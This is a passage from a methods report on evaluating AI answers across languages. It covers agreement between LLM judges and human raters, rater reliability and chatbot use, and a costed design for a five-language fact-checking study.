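Mu-SHROOM, a research competition in 14 languages, used a smaller unit. Entrants had to find the exact words in a model's output that were hallucinated, meaning made up or wrong. Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), who entered for English, describe the task in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* and note that the boundaries of a hallucination are hard to pinpoint. Suppose an answer gives Everest's height as 8,948 metres. One rater might mark only the wrong digit and another the whole phrase, although they agree about the error. If the guidelines for two languages settle this differently, their counts of wrong words will differ too.

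People disagree even on the simpler question of whether an output contains a hallucination. In the competition's forerunner, *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five people voted on each output. Many outputs received a middling number of votes, whereas nearly all would have received close to zero or close to five if hallucinations were obvious. The organisers concluded that their raters had no common view of what a hallucination is, although they allowed that a larger group might have shown a clearer split between the two extremes.

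### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can mark answers in every language at little cost. Vij and colleagues compared one with the institutes' human raters. The two disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on no more than 5%.

These rates do not show how good the judge is in each language, because the human raters and the prompts also differed between languages. The Farsi and Cantonese sets left out prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, the type that caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages. In French, the judge and the human raters agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so most of their disagreement seems to have been about what counts as a refusal.

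The Japanese institute published enough detail to show what mistakes the judge made. Among 400 answers from one model, people found 81 unacceptable. The judge missed 40 of those (49%) and rejected none of the answers that people had accepted. For the other model, it missed 19 of the 30 answers that people found unacceptable. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but it made both look safer and shrank the gap between their rates of unacceptable answers from about 13 percentage points to 7.5. Across the languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice.

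UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later test by the same network of institutes. The institutes tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in nine languages. One automated judge disagreed with the human raters about 23% of the time and another about 28%, and in most languages both judges were more lenient than the raters.

The higher disagreement rates don't necessarily mean that the later judges were worse, because chance alone would also produce more disagreement in the later test. In the first test, people accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. If a judge and a person each accept 80% of answers at random, they will disagree on 32% of them. In the later test, the agents passed only about 40% of the time in English, and random verdicts at that rate would disagree on 48%. Disagreement of 15% in the first test and 23% in the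 later one therefore both correspond to a kappa of about 0.5. This comparison is rough because the judges accepted fewer answers than people did in both tests.

### Marking short answers against a reference

Model judges do better when they only have to compare a short answer with a correct one. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) used GPT-4.1 models to mark answers in six languages. To check the marks, two native speakers per language labelled answers to the same 50 questions, with access to the reference answers. The models' marks matched the human labels on 90.3% of items overall. Kappa was between 0.75 and 0.83 in English, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian, but only 0.65 in Japanese.

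These figures are slightly inflated because Kyriakou and colleagues dropped the 21 of 300 items on which the two people disagreed. If the judge had been right on half of those, its overall agreement would have been 87.5%. The raters and the judge also only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing, without checking any facts.

The judge's errors in Japanese matter more than the kappa suggests, because nearly all of them went in one direction. The judge rejected 38% of the answers that people had accepted as correct, and accepted only one that they had rejected. Correcting for these errors could change how the languages rank. On one set of questions, the judge marked 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correct in Japanese and 17% in Russian. Correcting for the wrongly rejected answers raises the Japanese figure to about 23%, or to 19% if the judge also accepts 3% of wrong answers.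 Both estimates are above the Russian figure, but that figure would also need correcting, and 50 questions are too few to estimate either correction precisely.

For their other set of questions, Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to mark the French answers and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini to mark those in the remaining languages. The two judges agreed on 94.4% of a French test set, but nobody checked whether they agreed as well in Japanese. Any difference between the French and Japanese results on these questions could therefore partly reflect the change of judge.

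### Why agreement with people is an imperfect test of a judge

Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with human raters, but that judge may not be the most accurate. If the raters are correct on 85% of answers, a judge that is correct on 95%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with them only 81.5% of the time. A judge that is correct on 85% and makes exactly the same mistakes will agree with them every time. A popular misconception could easily lead the judge and the raters to make the same mistakes.

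Agreement can also be too high when the judge influences the raters. In the first joint test, raters could see the judge's verdict and reasons before giving their own, and the South Korean raters sometimes reconsidered after reading them. The true rate of disagreement was therefore probably higher than the published one. The Japanese institute recommends hiding this information from raters.

In other studies, people have less information than the judge. Haznitrama and Oh compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge, with native speakers who rated translated film dialogue. The judge and the speakers agreed on 75.4% of items, with a kappa of only 0.40. This low agreement is weak evidence against the judge, because only the judge could read the original line, and 18% to 43% of the types of criteria required knowledge of it. The speakers also marked 8% to 17% of items "unsure", and in three of the four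 languages they agreed with the judge much less on those items.

Comparing languages adds another difficulty, because a different human panel sets the standard in each one. Adjusting a judge to agree with each panel brings any difference in severity between the panels back into its scores, as may have happened with the Korean and Arabic ratings described earlier. But an unadjusted judge may itself be more lenient in some languages.

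Planted errors can test AI judges without relying on human agreement. Haznitrama and Oh altered translations so that each one broke a single known requirement, then checked whether the judges detected the error. GPT-5.4 caught 90% of the planted errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 81%, although GPT-5.4's agreement with the human raters (69.2%) was lower than Gemini's.

A judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error, so evaluators need to include correct answers too. Haznitrama and Oh found a related weakness by reversing the wording of their criteria, so that the right verdict changed from "yes" to "no". DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%, which suggests that it tended to answer "yes" whatever the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by only 6.1 points. To test judgments of truthfulness, evaluators could put the same true and false claims in answers in every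 language, then directly compare how often the judge rejects true claims and misses false ones. They would still need people who know each language to confirm that the true claims are true and the false ones false in that language.

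## Which trial practices carry over, and what would a sound study look like?

Most trial practices work for evaluating AI answers, and some work better there than for patients. None of them makes separate language panels equally strict, so a study that compares languages also needs answers that every panel judges. With two models, five languages and 400 questions in each language, such a study takes roughly 2,800 hours. Ranking the two models within each language takes about a third of that.

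### How a model's answer differs from a patient

Trial committees work from incomplete files and can miss things that a patient's local doctor knows. Model evaluation has no equivalent of that doctor, and evaluators can show the same answer unchanged to any number of raters, or to the same rater a month later.

A different problem for raters of AI answers is that they must look up the facts. A rater checking the dose of a medicine in Korean can probably find official guidance in that language, but one working in Swahili may find only English pages and could miss more errors for that reason alone.

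A model can also answer the same question differently on another day. Vij and colleagues based their results on one run per language, after three runs in English and two in Japanese had looked consistent enough. One run is reasonable for an average over hundreds of questions, but it is weak evidence about any single question. Developers also update their models, so evaluators should collect all answers within a few days and record the model version.

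Blinding here means hiding the model's name and, where possible, the study's hypothesis. Raters who know that the organisers expect worse answers in Swahili may look harder for errors in those answers. The organisers can tell raters that their task is to check facts, and explain the comparison between languages afterwards.

### The practices one by one

The costs in this table refer to the five-language study designed below.

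| Practice | What it would fix | Cost | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written definitions | Raters treating a rounded figure or missing exception differently | Four translations, and 25 to 40 short interviews to test the wording | Fully | Raters can point to the exact words that break a rule |
| Charter fixed in advance | Scoring rules chosen after someone has seen the results | A few days | Fully | Evaluators can collect every answer before rating starts |
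| Blinding | Favouring one model | A few hours | Partly | Style can give a model away, and local panels always know the language |
| Independent double rating | One rater's slips | 540 hours | Fully, within a language | Both raters see the same text, though they may share a national habit |
| Third-rater resolution | Disagreements between two raters | 81 hours | Partly | The third rater never sees an error that both others missed |
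| Certification | Raters with unusual standards | 350 hours, plus the test answers | Partly | Two panels can both pass and still differ in severity |
| Drift checks | Standards that change during the study | 80 hours | Fully | The text stays the same, so a changed verdict comes from the rater |
| Review of a random sample | Errors that both raters missed | 34 hours | Fully | Reviewers can repeat the whole check |
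| One central panel | Differences in severity between panels | About 1,070 hours of translation | Not for comparing languages | Only some languages' answers pass through a translator |

The random review takes little work, but evaluators often check only the answers that someone has flagged, as the European broadcasters did. Kahan and colleagues give a condition for when that is enough. Suppose the reviewers have false-alarm and miss rates of 5%, and the first raters have a false-alarm rate of 10%. Reviewing only flagged cases then matches having the reviewers check every case only if the first raters miss fewer than 4.7% of real errors. Few people who check unfamiliar facts under time pressure are likely to miss so few.

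### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters who have to look things up will be tempted to ask a chatbot, which can undo the benefit of a second rater. Suppose two raters each miss 20% of false claims, independently. They will both miss 4% of false claims. If they instead ask the same chatbot, which misses 15%, and accept its answers, each rater becomes more accurate, but both miss the same 15%. Because they agree, no third rater looks at those claims. If the chatbot is one of the models in the study, it is also judging its own answers.

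There is plenty of evidence that paid raters use AI tools, though most of it concerns people who write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in the survey. AI use would be harder to detect in true-or-false ratings because they have no writing style to check.

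*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's judgement. In the study, 410 people labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People followed the suggestions so readily that the mix of labels changed, and the models scored better when judged against those labels. People with suggestions also felt more confident, but they were no faster. In the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because the suggestions came with an extra question to answer.

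A plain date or dose should leave less room for suggestion than a theme, which is open to interpretation. Loosely worded or slightly outdated claims leave more room than plain dates or doses do, and these are the claims panels tend to disagree on.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, banned AI tools and put three attention checks among every 30 posts. It excluded a participant's ratings for a set of 30 after the participant failed two checks, and any single rating for which the participant had copied the text. The copying rule would not suit fact-checkers, who need to paste names and phrases into a search engine. The ban on AI tools would also be hard to enforce when search engines put AI summaries above their results.

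It seems more practical to require raters to link to a source for every claim they mark false and for a random tenth of those they mark true, and not to accept a chatbot's reply as a source. Raters could still use a chatbot to find the links, but organisers could open them and check whether they support the verdicts.

Statistical detection of cheating is less promising for factual questions than for opinions. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score for the information in human ratings that a language model's responses do not already contain. On a factual question, a careful rater and a good model should both reach the right answer, so a low score would not show that the rater had cheated.

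### The worked study: questions and claims

Suppose evaluators want to compare two models in English, French, Korean, Arabic and Swahili. They choose one country for each language (Ireland, France, South Korea, Egypt and Kenya), because the answer to a question about the law depends on the country.

Each language gets 400 questions, of which 300 are shared. The shared questions cover topics with the same answer everywhere, such as science, health and world history. Writers in each country produce 60 of them, and translators put them into the other four languages, so each language supplies an equal share of the originals. The other 100 are local questions that people in that country might really ask. The evaluators use all 400 to rank the models within a language, but only the shared ones to compare languages. Two models answering 400 questions in five languages produce 4,000 answers.

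Before rating starts, a native speaker who will not rate splits each answer into claims. This step is motivated by results from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 repeated evaluations. In the two with the least reproducible results, raters had to count things themselves, such as facts that contradicted the data. Counting is not always a problem, since a count of supported facts was much more reproducible. But errors are rarer than correct facts, and a small difference is proportionally larger when the count is small.

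Raters judge at most three claims per answer, so longer answers are not at a disadvantage: the claim that directly answers the question and two others chosen at random. They mark each claim "true", "false", "contested" or "cannot determine". A claim is false if the best available source contradicted it on the day the model answered. The guide gives borderline examples from all five countries, including a rounded dose that passes and one that fails.

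The main endpoint is the error rate, the share of answers whose direct claim is false. If an answer makes no direct claim, the evaluators count it as "no answer" and report the share of these answers next to the error rate.

### Recruiting and certifying the raters

Two raters per language would be too few. In *ReproHum #0033-05* (2025), Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues had two psychology students repeat an earlier check of 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms. All the definitions were in English, and the organisers followed the original procedure closely. These are the shares that both raters marked as wrong:

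| System | Original raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The system with the fewest errors the first time had the most the second time. If each pair of raters had judged a different language, the 41-point gap for the first system would have looked like a serious failure in one of them.

Language models that marked the same definitions ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters, and Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is probably closer to the truth. That is a reasonable guess, although the models may make the same mistakes as the original raters. Across the 26 evaluations, those with seven or more raters, or those with three or fewer response options, usually gave more similar results when repeated. These are only tendencies, because the evaluations also differed in many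 other ways.

The worked study therefore uses eight raters per language. All are native speakers who live in the chosen country and have fact-checking experience, for instance as journalists or librarians. Two have medical training and handle the health questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, likewise recommends combining native fluency with expertise when grading high-risk topics.

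The evidence for using experts is encouraging but limited. Florescu and colleagues found an alpha of 0.68 between two medical students on medical definitions, compared with 0.47 between the psychology students on the whole set. Two physics experts reached 0.79 on 42 definitions, but they both accepted only two of the 42 and disagreed on one other. If they had also disagreed on one of the two they both accepted, alpha would have been about 0.48.

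Agreement on error severity was only 0.13 among the psychology students and 0.37 to 0.51 among the experts, so the worked study leaves severity out of its main result.

To qualify, candidates spend three hours in training and then judge 40 answers, eight from each country. The direct claim is true in 28 of them and false in 12. A candidate passes with at most four false alarms (true claims rejected) and at most four misses (false claims accepted). Someone who rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 15% of false ones will fail about 4% of the time. But someone who rejects 20% of true claims has a 31% chance of staying within the false-alarm limit. The test removes the worst raters, but the organisers have to keep measuring those who pass.

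### Gold answers, bridge answers and the rating itself

For that purpose, the raters also judge 200 gold answers, mixed in with the others. These are real answers from older models, 40 from each language, in which experts from several countries have found 150 true direct claims and 50 false ones. Translators put each answer into the other four languages, so every panel judges all 200. The results give each panel's false-alarm and miss rates on the same material.

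The bridge answers are 100 of the study's own answers, 20 per language, chosen at random from the shared questions. Each panel already judges the 20 in its own language, and it also judges translations of the other 80. Evaluators use the bridge answers to test the gold answers. Suppose the gold results predict that the French panel will mark 8 percentage points more of the bridge answers false than the Korean panel, but the actual gap is 25. The gold answers were then probably too easy or the translations were faulty, and the evaluators should withhold the corrected comparison between those languages.

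The organisers pick two raters at random for each question, except that health questions go to the two raters with medical training. Both raters judge both models' answers, which appear in random order and without the models' names. If they disagree about an answer, a third rater sees the sources each of them used and decides. For a true-or-false verdict, this works like a majority vote of three raters, but only disputed answers need a third rating. Gold answers go through the same process, so the measured error rates apply to the whole procedure.

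Someone outside the panel then reviews a random 10% of the answers on which both raters agreed. If the reviewer finds no mistakes in the 68 answers sampled for a language, up to about 4% of the agreed verdicts could still be wrong. Each rater also judges 20 early answers again near the end.

| Ratings in each language | Number |
|---|---|
| 800 answers from the two models, two raters each | 1,600 |
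| 200 gold answers, two raters each | 400 |
| 80 translated bridge answers, two raters each | 160 |
| Third ratings, if the two raters disagree on 15% of all these | 162 |
| Random review of agreed answers | 68 |
| Early answers judged again, 20 for each of eight raters | 160 |
| **Total** | **2,550** |

The five languages together need 12,750 ratings. The 15% is an assumption. Florescu's medical students disagreed on 14% of definitions and the psychology students on 24%.

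### Analysis and stopping rules

The evaluators first compare the two models within each language, question by question. If the verdicts on the two differ for 20% of the 400 questions, the difference between the models' error rates has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.

Comparing languages is much less precise. Suppose a model errs on 15% of the shared questions, and each panel has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 15%. After the gold-answer correction described earlier, the standard error is 3.4 points for one language and 4.9 for the difference between two. A gap of less than about 9.5 points could therefore be due to chance. Doubling the shared questions to 600 would lower that only to about 8 points, because the gold answers also add uncertainty. The evaluators should publish the uncorrected rates too, so that readers can see how much the correction changed them.

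The charter should also fix the rules for stopping:

- If certified raters disagree on more than a quarter of the certification answers, the organisers rewrite the guide and test the raters again on new answers.
- If a panel's false-alarm rate on gold answers moves by more than ten points between the first and second half of the study, they pause, retrain the panel and have it repeat the second half. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large change.
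- If a rater fails the repeat check, a colleague judges that rater's later answers again.
- Nobody sees the models' results before rating ends, and nobody adds questions because a difference has narrowly missed significance.

Each rater has about 31 hours of rating to do. Spreading it over four weeks makes drift less likely than spreading it over a year. West and colleagues suggest that retraining is most useful in long studies where raters seldom use the scale.

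### What it costs, and two cheaper versions

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions and reference notes | 800 × 15 minutes | 200 |
| Translating the shared questions | 1,200 × 10 minutes | 200 |
| Translating gold, bridge and certification answers | 1,360 × 20 minutes | 453 |
| Expert checks of gold and certification answers | 240 × 3 experts × 15 minutes | 180 |
| Splitting answers into claims | 4,240 × 2 minutes | 141 |
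| Training and testing 50 candidates | 50 × 7 hours | 350 |
| Rating | 12,750 × 6 minutes | 1,275 |
| **Total** | | **2,799** |

Rating takes less than half of the total time. The six minutes per answer is a guess, and allowing ten would add 850 hours. Florescu and colleagues allowed six hours for rating 300 short definitions, but the raters reported taking about three, or 36 seconds per definition. Checking three claims against sources should take much longer. At the £12 an hour that Florescu and colleagues paid, the raters' training and work would cost about £19,500. Translators and experts would probably charge more.

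Evaluators with less money can drop languages or drop the comparison between them.

| Version | Ratings | Hours | What it can show | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full study | 12,750 | 2,800 | The better model in each language, and large differences in error rates between languages | Small differences between languages |
| Two languages, same method | 5,100 | 1,200 | The same for one pair of languages | The other three languages |
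| Ranking only, five languages | 3,600 | 885 | The better model in each language | All comparisons of error rates between languages, and the local questions |

The ranking-only version keeps the 300 shared questions, has no gold or bridge answers, and uses four certified raters per language. One rater judges both models' answers to each question side by side, and a second rater repeats this for a random fifth of the questions. If the verdicts on the two models differ for 25% of questions, the margin of error is about 5.7 points.

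This version is good value for anyone who only needs to choose a model for each market. Readers will still be tempted to use its results to compare the languages, so the evaluators should publish each model's lead within a language rather than a table of five error rates.

### What to report

Repeating or checking an evaluation requires knowing how it was done, and published papers seldom include enough detail. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations that the ReproHum project could repeat. Of 116 suitable papers from 2018 to 2022, fewer than 5% gave enough public information, and the number of raters was unclear in 59 papers. When the team wrote to the authors, 39% replied, and only 20 supplied enough detail to proceed.

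Those 20 papers contained 28 experiments. None had an explicit training session for raters, and only one had a practice session. The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. More than 90% of the 116 papers involved English, so there is even less evidence about multilingual panels.

The project recommends the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for describing one experiment. In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2024) advise researchers to complete it before the experiment, as part of registering the plan, and to update it afterwards. It can therefore cover much of what a trial charter covers. Version 3.0 also includes a question on whether raters agree with their own earlier ratings. The datasheet was not designed for comparing language panels, so a multilingual study needs some additions.

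| Topic | What to report | Does HEDS 3.0 ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Registered endpoint, sample size calculation and stopping rules, with any later changes | Mostly |
| Answers | Model versions, dates, prompts, number of runs and how the sample was chosen | Sampling only |
| Raters | Number, country, expertise, pay, recruitment and any link to the researchers | Yes |
| Instructions | Exact wording in every language, and how translators tested it | Wording only |
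| Training | Test answers, pass mark, number who failed, and the false-alarm and miss rates of those who passed | Training only |
| Sources and AI tools | What raters could consult, the rule on chatbots and the ratings removed | Removed ratings only |
| Agreement | Between raters in each panel, and between each rater's first and second verdicts | Yes |
| Comparison of panels | Each panel's error rates on gold answers, and the average difference on bridge answers | No |
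| Results | False, contested, undetermined and missing answers in each language, before and after correction | Partly |
| Ethics and data | Ethical approval, and a link to the individual ratings and sources | Mostly |

The form expects a single answer to most questions, but panels may differ in recruitment and training, so evaluators should complete a separate form for each panel. The Frontier Model Forum similarly asks evaluators to report results and rater disagreement by language instead of giving one overall score. It also asks them to validate any LLM judge separately in each language, and they should include those checks in the same record.
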